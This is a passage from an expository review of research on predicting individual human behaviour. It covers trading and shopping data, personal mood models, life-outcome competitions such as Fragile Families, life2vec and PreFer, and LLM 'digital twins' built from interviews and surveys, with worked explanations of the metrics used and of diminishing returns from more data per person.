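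A wallet isn't necessarily a person, either. One trader can run several wallets, several people can share one, and some wallets belong to automated programs. Yang and colleagues ended their data in December 2025 because trading volume jumped the following month, plausibly from more automated trading. Their filters removed wallets with very bursty activity, but some of the remaining predictability may still belong to software. (Accuracy also rose with the amount of history, steeply at first in the case of final positions.)

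Scores are much lower when the model must choose among many possible actions. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 31,865 real online shopping sessions containing 230,965 actions. Models had to produce the shopper's exact next step, such as a click on a particular link or a search for a particular phrase. The best model using prompting alone was right 11.86% of the time. Fine-tuning a much smaller model on real sessions raised this to 17.26%. Blind guessing would score close to zero, because a shopping page offers dozens of things to click and a search box accepts anything. An accuracy of 12% here may therefore represent more skill than 53% on a two-way choice. The models worked mainly from earlier steps in the same session, so this is largely a test of predicting shoppers in general.

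All these models learn from many people. In *Personalized Prediction of Behaviors and Experiences*, Beck and Jackson (2022) instead built separate models for each of 104 American students. For about two weeks, the students answered short surveys on their phones about their mood, their situation and what they had just been doing, completing 57 each on average. These were self-reports, not passive logs. The models learned from the first three-quarters of a student's surveys, then predicted whether that student would report feeling lonely, procrastinating or studying in the next survey, about four hours later.

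Average accuracy was 87% for loneliness, 82% to 83% for procrastination and 77% to 79% for studying, depending on the statistical method. The average AUCs were much weaker, at 0.70 to 0.76, 0.69 to 0.70 and 0.63 to 0.68 respectively, probably because most answers were "no", which raises accuracy but not AUC.

Beck and Jackson emphasise that the models predicted some students very accurately and others hardly at all, and that no two students had the same set of useful predictors. Some of this variation must be chance. Each model was tested on about 14 surveys, the final quarter of 57, and a model that is right 80% of the time in the long run could easily score anything from 60% to 100% on so few. With about 43 surveys for training and up to 68 candidate variables, the method would also select different variables for different students even if the same causes applied to all of them.

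The study also lacks a direct comparison with a general model. *Personalized mood prediction from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones* makes that comparison for mood, using passive phone data. Among 143 people with at least five mood assessments in the test period, person-specific models made statistically significant predictions of at least one dimension of mood for 79.0%, compared with 58.7% and 65.7% for two versions of a general model. Where predictions succeeded, the person-specific models typically accounted for 47% of the variation in mood, against 24% for the simpler general model.

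Mollgaard and colleagues found the opposite among Danish students, whose own histories added almost nothing to pooled statistics. This is probably because they were predicting movement rather than mood. Unlike movement, mood has signs that vary from person to person. An evening at home with the phone switched off may be a good sign for one person and a bad one for another, and we can tell which only from each person's own record.

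### Later life

The Fragile Families Challenge, the competition behind Lundberg and colleagues' interviews, remains the standard example of failure to predict life outcomes. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports valid entries from 160 teams. The teams used data on 4,242 families, from the child's birth to age nine, to predict six outcomes at age 15. Two concerned the child (school grades and "grit", or perseverance) and four concerned the household (eviction, material hardship, a caregiver's layoff and a caregiver's job training). The teams had the true outcomes for half of the families to train their models on.

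The score was R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from predicting the average for everyone:

R² = 1 – Σ(y – ŷ)² / Σ(y – ȳ)²

Here y is the true outcome, ŷ is the model's prediction and ȳ is the average in the training data. A score of 0 means the model does no better than predicting that average, and 1 means its predictions are perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² uses squared errors, a score of 0.2 means the typical error is only 11% smaller than when predicting the average (√0.8 ≈ 0.89), and a score of 0.05 means it is less than 3% smaller.

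A simple benchmark with four variables did nearly as well as the winners and beat many other entries. It used the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, plus the same outcome, or a close proxy, measured when the child was nine. The teams used widely varying methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. All the teams tended to predict poorly for the same families, usually those whose outcomes were far from average.

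A few years later, a model called life2vec seemed to contradict this. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) wrote that with highly detailed data "a different picture of individual-level predictability emerges". They used Danish national registers, which record every resident's jobs, income, address and hospital contacts to the day. They turned each record into a short "sentence" of artificial words, where a word might stand for a diagnosis, an occupation or one of a hundred income levels. Together, a person's sentences form a long text that describes their life.

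The researchers first trained the model to fill in hidden words and detect whether events were in the right order, so that it learned how the events of a life relate to one another. They then trained it to predict a particular outcome. The main one was whether a person aged 35 to 65 would survive the four years from January 2016, given their records from 2008 to 2015.

Life2vec was right 78.8% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of survivors and people who died. The paper scores it with a corrected form of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between yes-or-no predictions and outcomes and is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Life2vec scored 0.41, 11% better than the baselines, which included actuarial tables and simpler neural networks. If that margin is relative, the best baseline scored about 0.37.

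Life2vec also predicted who would leave Denmark, with about 73% accuracy on one of the study's measures, according to Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?*. It was less convincing on personality, where it predicted answers significantly better than an older type of neural network on only two of four questions about extraversion. The preprint by Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) also lists the causes of five deaths among people whom the model had placed close to the safest group. Two were accidents, and the others were from a brain tumour, cervical cancer and a heart attack, all hard to predict from a record of jobs and hospital visits.

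Few social scientists have data on millions of people, as Life2vec's developers did. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) used data on about 65,000 members of a German household panel. They wrote out each person's life events in ordinary words and fine-tuned a language model with 24 billion parameters on them. The model already contained general knowledge, such as that an apprenticeship often leads to a vocational certificate. Its task was to predict the next recorded event, and the person's age when it happened, from a life history cut off at a random point.

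The model named the right type of event 61.6% of the time, against 58.2% for XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees. It got both the event and the age right 35.3% of the time, against 15.0% for XGBoost, so most of its advantage is in timing. It was also better at predicting that the next event would be the person's death (29.8% against 10.3%). Some events are easy to predict, since the start of military service is nearly always followed by its end. In this task, there is also always another event to predict. Predicting whether someone will marry or fall ill within the next three years is often harder, because most people won't experience the event in that time.

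In the PreFer competition, 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which residents of the Netherlands aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023 (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict*). One version of the task used a long-running survey, with 1,382 people whose outcomes were known. The other used population registers covering about six million people, including about four million for training.

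The competition scored entries by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (P), the share of predicted births that happened, and recall (R), the share of actual births that the model predicted. F1 equals 2PR/(P + R) and is high only if both are high. The best survey model scored 0.76, with a precision of 91% and a recall of 66%. The best register model scored 0.59, with a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%. Both winners were ensembles of decision trees. A version of life2vec and a fine-tuned language model were also entered in the register contest, and both scored 0.57.

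PreFer also helps explain why life2vec's results look so much better than those of the Fragile Families Challenge. In the register data, 15% of people had a child. The winning model identified 64% of them and correctly predicted that 91% of the others would not have one. We can use these rates to calculate how the same predictions would have scored on other measures.

| Measure | Winning register model | Same prediction for everyone |
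|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87% | 85% (no one has a child) |
| Accuracy on a balanced sample | 77.5% | 50% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.52 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.26 (everyone has a child) |

On a balanced sample, Sivak and colleagues' model would be right 77.5% of the time, almost the same as life2vec's 78.8%. Its Matthews correlation is higher than life2vec's 0.41, but the two aren't strictly comparable, because the coefficient depends on how common the outcome is and life2vec's version adjusts for people whose outcome is unknown. Although the results are similar, Sivak and colleagues call theirs "moderate", while life2vec's developers call theirs accurate.

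Balancing matters most for rare outcomes. Suppose that 2% of a middle-aged population will die within four years, and that a model correctly classifies 78.8% of those who die and 78.8% of those who survive. Among 100,000 people, it flags 1,576 of the 2,000 who will die, along with 20,776 who won't. Only about 7% of the people flagged will die within four years. The model could still be useful for deciding whom to invite for a health check, since those flagged have more than three times the average risk.

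Accuracy also depends on the outcome being predicted. Serious illness often appears in hospital records before death, and life2vec did better on people with more health events in their records. A mother's answers when her child is nine are much less informative about whether she will lose her job six years later. The differences between methods were fairly small in all three projects. The best model in the Fragile Families Challenge was only slightly better than a model with four variables, life2vec beat its baselines by 11%, and the most elaborate models in PreFer did slightly worse than decision trees.

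In PreFer, the winning models' F1 scores were three times as high as those of a simple demographic model, but part of this gain comes from the choice of threshold. The demographic model predicted a birth only when it put the probability above 50%, which is rare, while the competitors could choose a threshold that maximised F1. As a result, the demographic model scored only 0.25 on the survey and 0.19 on the registers, whereas predicting a birth for everyone would have scored 0.36 and 0.26.

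A much tougher baseline used only people's stated intentions about whether and when to have children. It scored 0.64 on the survey, and only 38% of the submitted models beat it. When the organisers removed the intentions from two strong models, performance dropped substantially, even though the models still had thousands of other answers to use.

This is probably the main reason 26 years of registers on millions of people predicted no better than a survey of about a thousand. The two F1 scores aren't directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample, but the registers still did no better after the organisers adjusted for this, or when both were tested on the same people. More register data of the same kind would hardly help, since the winning model improved very little beyond about 100,000 training examples. However, adding the register model's predictions to the survey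 model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people who were in both sources.

To estimate the best score any model could reach, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which having a child depends only on age, partnership, intentions and biological chance. Couples who want a child try every month, but when they conceive and whether the pregnancy survives depend on chance. A few others have a child because contraception fails. A model given age, partnership and intentions reaches an F1 of 0.94 on the simulated survey if contraceptive failure causes 1% of births, and 0.86 if it causes 17%, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned. The best score on real data, 0.76, is well below both.

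The true ceiling is probably lower than the simulation suggests, because the simulation leaves out couples who separate, change their minds or put off trying for a child, and single people who meet a partner. Of 337 women in the survey who had a partner and said they expected no more children, 12 had one within three years.

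## Can a language model answer as a particular person would?

In the PreFer competition, a few questions about people's plans for children were more useful for prediction than 26 years of register data. Digital twins also rely on what people say about themselves in an interview or a questionnaire.

The two largest tests of this idea seem to contradict each other. Park and colleagues found that a model given a person's interview and questionnaire closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the rate at which people repeat their own answers. Peng and colleagues found that a model given more than 500 of a person's answers was hardly more accurate than one given 14 demographic facts. The results probably differ mostly because the models had to predict different things.

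### Building a twin and removing the answers

For their two-hour interviews, Park and colleagues used a shortened script from the American Voices Project, a large interview study of life in the United States. Researchers outside the team wrote the script, so it was not tailored to the test questions. The AI interviewer read out 99 scripted questions, first asking for the participant's life story. After each answer, a language model decided whether to move on or ask a follow-up. It asked an average of 82 follow-ups per interview, and a typical participant spoke about 6,500 words.

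Each prompt for a twin contained the transcript and up to four survey questions with their answer options. The model, Claude Opus 5.5, picked one option for each question. For comparison, the researchers replaced the transcript with five demographic facts (age, gender, race, ideology and party), a paragraph that participants had written about themselves, or their other survey answers. A final version contained both the transcript and those survey answers.

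The researchers dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. One asked whether the participant's mother had worked, which the interviewer had asked in almost the same words. With all 27 included, the interview twins would have scored 72.4% instead of 69.4%. For twins that received survey answers, the researchers deleted the target question from the prompt each time. When the target was a personality trait, they deleted every question about that trait.

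Deleting only the target question and its answer still leaves some closely related answers in the prompt. When a model is asked whether someone disapproves of sex before marriage, the prompt includes what that person thinks about sex between 14- to 16-year-olds. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can fill gaps in a questionnaire, but it is easier than predicting an opinion on a subject the questionnaire did not cover.

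### A familiar survey

The table shows results on the 150 General Social Survey questions that remained. The last column gives the share of the gap between the most common answer and people's own retest that was closed.

| Information used | Accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the most common answer) | 59.3% | 0% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 2% |
| Five demographic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
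| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Interview and survey answers, after fine-tuning on other participants | 75.2% | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Demographics were almost useless for predicting individuals. Interviews and survey answers were equally useful overall, but interview twins were better at predicting facts about people's lives and how people describe themselves, while survey twins were better at predicting moral and political attitudes. People talking about their lives mention their jobs and health without prompting, but seldom give their view on a particular policy. A model that read 200 of the transcripts found the answer stated outright for 32% of the questions about facts and behaviour, but for only 2% of those about politics.

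Interview twins beat demographic twins only partly because some answers can be found in the transcript. They were still five points ahead on questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied.

The fine-tuned model was Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Given the interviews and survey answers, it scored 69.0% before fine-tuning and 75.2% after. Fine-tuning it with only demographics as input gave 62.2%, so other people's answers are of little use to a model given almost no information about the target person. Decision trees reached 72.6%. They were also trained on other participants' answers to the target questions, but used survey answers and demographics instead of interviews. The prompted twin matched their accuracy without being given anyone's answer to the question, so a twin can respond to a question that nobody has answered yet.

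### Personality, and games for money

Richer data also improved predictions of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The correlation between predicted and actual scores across one person's five traits rose from 0.73 with demographics to 0.86 with interview and survey answers, compared with 0.95 for people's own retest. Much of the 0.73 comes from what most people have in common, as with other correlations across one person's answers. The demographic twins' average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as for giving everyone the average score. The error fell to 0.47 with interview and survey answers, compared with 0.30 for the retest.

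The participants also played five economic games, with a bonus that depended on how they played. In the dictator game, they divided $5 between themselves and another participant. In the trust game, they could send part of $3 to someone who received three times the amount sent and decided how much to return. They also played the trust game in the second person's role. The other two games were the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which contributions to a shared pot were doubled and divided equally among the players.

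The extra data didn't improve predictions in these games. With choices on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 on average when they were retested. The transcripts contained almost nothing relevant, because the model that searched them found a basis for inferring a choice in only 5.5% of cases. Without such evidence, the twins reverted to the model's default. In the trust game, real participants sent 68% of their money on average, while every kind of twin sent between 51% and 59%, close to the 50% that the model sent when given no information about the player.

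What people say about themselves may also be a poor guide to what they do when money is at stake. Park and colleagues suggest adding observed behaviour to the self-reports. The Polymarket results support this, as including past trades raised accuracy in predicting future trades by about 20 points.

### New questions

Peng and colleagues built their twins from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Olivier Toubia and colleagues released in 2025. It contains just over 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. Each person spent about two and a half hours answering them over four sessions. More than half the questions come from personality tests. The others cover demographics, reasoning ability, economic preferences, willingness to buy products at various prices, and classic experiments on biases in judgement.

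The paper that introduced the dataset reported that the twins predicted held-out answers with about 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the accuracy with which people matched their own earlier answers on a retest. But it didn't compare the twins with predictions from demographics alone, and the test questions came from well-known experiments that were probably in the model's training text.

For a harder test, a team of 23 researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects close to the researchers' specialisms, including hiring algorithms, misinformation, privacy, luxury goods and political fairness. The team registered 164 outcomes in advance, and 1,784 people took part in at least one study. Each person's twin, a GPT-4.1 model with the person's full record in its prompt, then answered the same questions.

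| Information used | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No personal data, model only | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here gives credit for near misses. The difference in accuracy between twins built from the full record and those built from demographics is small enough to be chance. The correlation did improve with the full record, so those twins were somewhat better at ranking people. But some of the 0.20 correlation doesn't come from predicting individuals. Participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, which is how a model with no personal data could reach 0.08.

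A correlation this low leaves almost no room for accuracy to improve. If predictions correlate with answers at r, then even with ideal scaling their root-mean-square error is √(1 – r²) times the error from always predicting the average. That makes the error 1.1% smaller with demographics (r = 0.145, unrounded) and 2.0% smaller with the full record (r = 0.197). The extra 500 answers could therefore hardly have produced a visible gain in accuracy, even with ideal scaling.

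The low correlation could mean that the model made poor use of the records, or that the records contained little information relevant to the new questions. To find out, the researchers trained a separate decision-tree model for each of 106 outcomes, using the same records plus other participants' answers to the question. Even when trained on 650 people, these models had an average correlation below 0.29, so the low correlation was mostly due to the limited information in the records. The twins' correlation matched that of decision-tree models trained on about 180 people, but their accuracy matched only that of models trained on about 75.

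The twins did relatively well on questions about personality, social behaviour and technology. They did worse on politics and on questions where one answer is more respectable than the others, probably because they tended to give that answer.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also identified five patterns in the twins' errors. The first, which they call insufficient individuation, is that the twins stayed too close to what the model would say about anybody. Twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed on average by 0.175 from the answer of a model with no personal data, but by 0.252 from the real person's.

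The second is stereotyping. A twin given the full record differed by 0.132 from one given only demographics, so hundreds of extra answers did little to move the predictions away from those for the person's demographic group.

These distances are hard to interpret. Two twins will usually be closer to each other than either is to a person, because people's answers contain noise and two versions of one model share the same tendencies. Low variation can also be appropriate when predicting individuals. If predictions correlate with answers at 0.2, scaling them to minimise squared error gives them a standard deviation one fifth that of the answers. Spreading them out to match the population would make the individual predictions worse. The low variation is a serious problem, though, for someone who wants a thousand twins to stand in for a thousand people.

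Representation bias means accuracy differs between groups. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views or moderate religious attendance.

Ideological bias is a consistent lean in the answers. The twins' answers expressed more belief that others are fair and trustworthy, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and more comfort with hiring algorithms than the answers of the people they represented.

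The last distortion is hyper-rationality, or knowing and reasoning too well. The twins gave perfect answers to factual questions that real participants got wrong. They also failed to reproduce the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. However, they did show a strong default effect, the tendency to accept a preselected option, in a classic study but not in a newly designed one, probably because the model had read about the classic study.

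Park and colleagues repeated these checks on their own twins, with much better results.

| Measure | Demographic twins | Interview-and-survey twins | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in survey answers, relative to participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Agreement with the person, minus agreement with a model given no personal data | –14 points | +10 points | +23 points |
| Agreement with the person, minus agreement with the demographic twin | – | +4 points | +19 points |
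| Accuracy gap between education groups | 6.9 points | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Average shift in the mean answer (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Share of money sent in the trust game | 54% | 52% | 68% |

The third row reverses the stereotyping result. Twins with both an interview and survey answers matched the real person 73% of the time and the demographic twin 69% of the time. Twins with only one of these sources still matched the demographic twin slightly more often than the real person, and twins with only a self-written paragraph did so much more often (75% against 60%).

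This doesn't prove that richer data reduces stereotyping in general. A model has a reason to depart from its guess about the group when a person's record is informative about the question, but without useful information, that guess is a sensible prediction. On that view, stereotyping mostly results from missing information, and the two teams could have reached opposite findings because only one set of records was informative about its test questions. Hyper-rationality, however, persisted in both studies, and in the economic games neither richer data nor fine-tuning reduced it overall.

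### Predicting a change of mind

In both large studies, the twins predicted answers that people gave in their actual circumstances. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether models can predict how someone's views would change if their circumstances did. A chatbot interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (rules on what may be built where). In a separate questionnaire, they rated their support for a policy and the importance of various reasons. They then gave new ratings for hypothetical changes, such as keeping camera footage for only two days.

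The easier task was to infer a current belief from the interview, such as whether more reliable technology would make the person more or less favourable to cameras. The harder task was to predict the new ratings. A predicted rating counted as correct if it came within two points of the actual rating on a ten-point scale, or one point on a five-point scale.

| Method | Current beliefs | Ratings after a change |
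|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| Most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.6% |
| The person's own retest | 84.8% | 85.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model on the harder task, beat the most common answer by about ten points on both tasks. That closed 54% of the gap between the most common answer and the retest for current beliefs, but only 38% for changed beliefs. GPT-5-mini and several versions of Qwen beat the most common answer by less than a point on the harder task.

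The models had the most difficulty predicting that a person would change their mind at all. On healthcare, GPT-4o had only 49% accuracy in predicting whether a change occurred, but 89% accuracy in predicting its direction. The models tended to predict that people would keep their views.

These figures are rougher than those from the larger studies. The retest figures come from just 13 people, and participants reported how they thought they would react, which may differ from how they would actually react. The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

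Li and colleagues found that an interview helped GPT-4o predict a person's answers mainly when it came from that person and covered the same topic. With demographics alone, GPT-4o scored 58.5% on current beliefs and 39.8% on changed ratings, both lower than always guessing the most common answer. With a different participant's interview on the same topic, it scored 39.3% on changed ratings, so the benefit of the right interview didn't come simply from reading about the topic. The right person's interview on a different topic, such as cameras when the questions were about zoning, also helped little, with scores of 58.6% on current beliefs and 44.6% on changed ratings.

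### Why the two large studies disagree

Park and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both found that demographics added only about one point to what a method with no personal data achieved. A rich record added about 12 points beyond demographics in one study, but 0.2 points in the other.

Differences in scoring explain some of this. One team counted only exact matches and the other gave credit for near misses, so a point on one scale isn't equivalent to a point on the other. The headline correlations aren't comparable either, because the 0.86 for personality was calculated across one person's traits and the 0.20 was calculated across people. But the supplement to Park and colleagues' paper also gives correlations across people for the interview twins.

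| Target | Interview twins | The person's own retest |
|---|---|---|
| Survey questions with ordered answers | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Personality traits | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Economic games | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The survey figures are estimates of the correlation between the attitudes underlying the answers, which tends to be higher than the correlation between the answers themselves. Even so, 0.57 is far above 0.20. Using the same kind of correlation makes the personality result much less striking but doesn't remove the disagreement.

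The baselines also differed. The demographic twins in the interview study used five facts about a person, while those in the 19 new studies used 14, including religion, religious attendance, income, employment and marital status. Some of the accuracy that the interview team credited to rich data would therefore have counted as demographics in the new studies. This can't be the main explanation, because Peng and colleagues' full twins were also only 1.4 points more accurate than a model with no personal data.

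The choice of model seems to explain even less of the disagreement. In an earlier analysis of the interview study, which used GPT-4o, an interview raised accuracy by 9.4 points over demographics, compared with 9.0 points for Claude Opus 5.5. Switching models also didn't fix the twins' poor performance in the 19 new studies.

The remaining explanation is how closely the record relates to the question. The General Social Survey covers work, family, religion, politics and trust, and a two-hour conversation about someone's life covers many of the same topics. Personality scores and reasoning tests are much less informative about whether a person would share a particular article or accept a hiring algorithm. Gains within the interview study were likewise large on survey questions, where the transcript often contained or implied the answer, and absent on the economic games, where it almost never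 did. GPT-4o's failure when given interviews on the wrong topic is also consistent with this explanation.

The models trained on other participants' answers support this explanation, because their results show how much information the records contained. Decision trees came within seven points of people's own consistency on the General Social Survey, but similar models stayed below an average correlation of 0.29 on the new questions. The two sets of twins differ much less when compared with these models. The interview twins were about as accurate as decision trees trained on 200 participants, and the twins in the new studies had about the same correlation as trees trained on 180.

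The model's familiarity with the General Social Survey may also have helped. The survey has run since the 1970s, and its results are widely available online. A model could have learned which survey answers tend to go together, and used those patterns once it had some of a person's other answers. Knowing the most popular answers can't explain the gain, because the demographic twins used the same model and scored only 60.4%.

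The case for twins is strongest when the person has already spoken about the subject or something close to it. Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion would be of little use for predicting exercise. But companies and researchers mostly want answers to new questions, and Peng and colleagues tested twins on such questions. They also point out that outsiders couldn't check how far the earlier study's interviews overlapped with its test questions. The screening described above partly addresses this concern, but the transcripts remain private, and several members of that study's team have since founded companies that simulate human behaviour. For a question unlike anything in a person's record, a correlation of about 0.2 is the better guide to how well a twin can predict the answer.

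### Can twins replace some of the participants?

Researchers may not need every twin to be accurate. If twins carry some information about individuals, researchers could interview fewer people and use twins to make up the difference. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, worked out how good the twins would have to be.

Suppose that n people answer a question, and that twins predict the answers of those n people and of N others. Simply adding the twins' answers to the real ones would import the model's biases into the result. A safer estimate of the population average is

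θ = λ × (average prediction for the N others) + average of (answer – λ × prediction) for the n people

The first part uses the twins, and the second uses the real answers to correct the twins' average error. The weight λ runs from 0, which ignores the twins, to 1, which uses their predictions in full. With the best choice of λ, the twins can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most

ρ² / (1 + n/N)

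where ρ is the correlation between predictions and answers across people. The average error of the twins doesn't appear in the formula, because the real answers correct it. What counts is whether the twins know who will answer higher than whom.

Even with an unlimited supply of twins, a correlation of 0.197 reduces the variance by 3.9%, which makes 100 participants as informative as 104. A correlation of 0.56, which the interview twins reached on personality, would make them as informative as 146. Replacing a tenth of the participants requires a correlation above about 0.32, because the squared correlation must exceed 0.1.

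Wang and colleagues applied this to 12 experiments in Twin-2K-500, using twins based on GPT-4.1-mini. Each experiment compares two groups that saw different versions of a question. They first removed the average difference between the groups, since a twin can predict that difference without knowing anything about individuals. The median correlation that remained was 0.028, and the highest was 0.26. They then simulated studies with 10% fewer participants than planned, 500 times for each experiment. At the experiments' real sample sizes, the twins never made up the shortfall.

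Twins can reproduce an average effect without predicting individual answers. In the experiment on framing, which tests whether wording changes people's choices, the change in wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94. But the correlation between twins and people within each group was 0.003, so the twins' answers contained no information about which people would give unusually high or low answers.

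Those experiments may be an especially hard test, since a personality questionnaire is little help in predicting who will be misled by a question's wording. Wang and colleagues therefore had models predict how much Democrats and Republicans exaggerate each other's hostility, a subject to which each person's record was clearly relevant. They compared six models, all of which were given the person's party. The best average correlation was 0.22, for GPT-5.4, and the largest reduction in variance was 6.9%. Longer descriptions of the person improved some models' predictions and worsened others'.

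Using twins to plan a study is also risky. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on both people and twins, and even the twins with interviews and survey answers showed effects a median of 4.9 times as large as those in people. In the four experiments where people showed more than a negligible effect, a researcher who used the interview twins to choose a sample size would recruit 3 to 20 people per group, but would need 21 to 145 based on the effects in people.

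## How much data about one person is enough?

A single record is usually weak evidence about a person. Someone who likes a page about rock climbing may be adventurous, or may have a cousin who runs it. More records help because such unrelated influences tend to cancel out, but each new record removes less of the remaining error than the one before it.

### Why each extra record adds less

In 1910 the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula for this effect. If we average n signals about a person, such as likes or answers, then

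r_n = n r / (1 + (n – 1) r)

Here r is the correlation between any two of the signals across people. The reliability of the average, r_n, is how strongly it would correlate with the average of another n signals of the same kind.

The formula treats each signal as the person's true level on some trait plus random error. If a signal's variance is 1, differences in true level account for r of it and error accounts for 1 – r. Averaging n signals leaves the variance from true levels at r but shrinks the variance from error to (1 – r)/n. True levels therefore account for r / (r + (1 – r)/n) of the average's variance, which is the formula rearranged.

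For very weak signals, with r = 0.05, it gives these values:

| Number of signals | Reliability of the average | Correlation with the true level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 300 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The last column is the square root of the reliability. The first ten signals bring the correlation to 0.59, while going from 300 to 1,000 signals adds only 0.02.

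This assumes that every signal measures the same stable thing equally well, and that the signals' random errors are independent. Real records often break these assumptions. For example, likes given on the same evening all reflect the person's mood that evening. If the errors in any two signals correlate at c, then n signals are equivalent to only n / (1 + (n – 1)c) independent ones. With c = 0.1, 300 signals are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones, and their reliability drops from 0.94 to 0.34.

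The signals may also measure something other than the target, in which case averaging them gives a precise estimate of the wrong thing. If the trait behind the signals correlates with the target response at 0.2, averaging more of them will not raise the correlation above 0.2. This may be roughly what happened to the digital twins in Peng and colleagues' study. Each twin had about 128,000 characters of its person's answers, but the twins' predictions correlated with responses to new questions at only 0.20.

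Apart from the effect of averaging, returns also diminish because a longer record increasingly repeats facts the model already has. People tend to mention the main facts of their lives early and often. Some questions depend on only one fact, such as whether a person has a job, and a second mention of that fact adds nothing.

### What happens when researchers vary the amount

The best-known measured curve of accuracy against amount of data predates language models. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) predicted Facebook users' personality scores from their likes. They compared the predictions with judgements by people who knew the users, and with earlier research on how accurately different kinds of acquaintance judge personality.

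| Human judge | Typical correlation with the person's own questionnaire | Likes the model needed to do better |
|---|---|---|
| Work colleague | 0.27 | 10 |
| Friend or housemate | 0.45 | 70 |
| Family member | 0.50 | 150 |
| Spouse | 0.58 | 300 |

Matching a spouse's accuracy took 30 times as many likes as matching a colleague's, and the correlation roughly doubled. The Spearman-Brown formula with r = 0.05 gives 0.59 and 0.97 for the same two numbers of likes. The measured curve also flattens, but at a much lower level, as we would expect if likes reflect many things besides personality. The comparison with human judges somewhat favours the computer, because the target was the person's own questionnaire and the model had learned from thousands of other people's answers to it, which no spouse had seen.

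Returns diminish even faster with interviews. Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of the questions and answers from each transcript and ran their interview twins again. Accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Twins given five demographic facts scored 60.4%, so a fifth of the interview kept 74% of the full interview's advantage over them. The correlation for personality fell from 0.83 to 0.80.

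Repetition probably explains much of this. A typical interview had about 180 exchanges, so about 36 remained. A fact mentioned in only one exchange had a 20% chance of being kept, but one mentioned in five had a 67% chance of being kept at least once (1 – 0.8^5).

A 24-minute interview might not do as well. The exchanges left after random deletion came from all over a two-hour conversation, so they still touched on most of its topics. An interviewer who stopped after 24 minutes might never have reached politics. But an interviewer who knew they had only 24 minutes could choose the most useful questions, whereas these exchanges were kept at random.

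Park and colleagues also had a language model turn each transcript into bullet points, which kept the facts but lost the person's way of speaking. Twins given these summaries scored 68.7%, keeping 91% of the full interview's advantage, so most of the useful information was in what people said rather than how they said it. Results like these also matter for privacy, since the law in some places requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need.

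Extra text from social media posts did not always help. Di Cursi and colleagues gave GPT-4 progressively more of each of the six longest texts in their Facebook sample. As the text grew, GPT-4's error fell on some traits but stayed flat, fluctuated or rose on others. On the longest text, the smaller open models fluctuated more than GPT-4, and Gemma stopped giving valid answers beyond about 3,500 words.

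Di Cursi and colleagues cite earlier Twitter research in which trait estimates varied much less once there were 100 tweets, and settled further by about 200. The two findings are compatible because the Spearman-Brown formula describes how steady an estimate becomes, and a steady estimate can still be wrong. Six texts are also very few, and a newer model might make better use of them. In HugAgent, the test of whether models can predict changed views, extra interview rounds did not reliably help either.

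### Behaviour logs flatten more slowly

How quickly the curve flattens depends on what is being predicted. Yang and colleagues varied the length of the trading history they gave to models for 100 of their Polymarket wallets. When the models predicted which side of a market a wallet ended up on, a modest amount of history raised accuracy steeply and provided much of the benefit. When they predicted the direction of the next trade, lengthening the raw list of past trades continued to help, and accuracy was highest with the full visible history.

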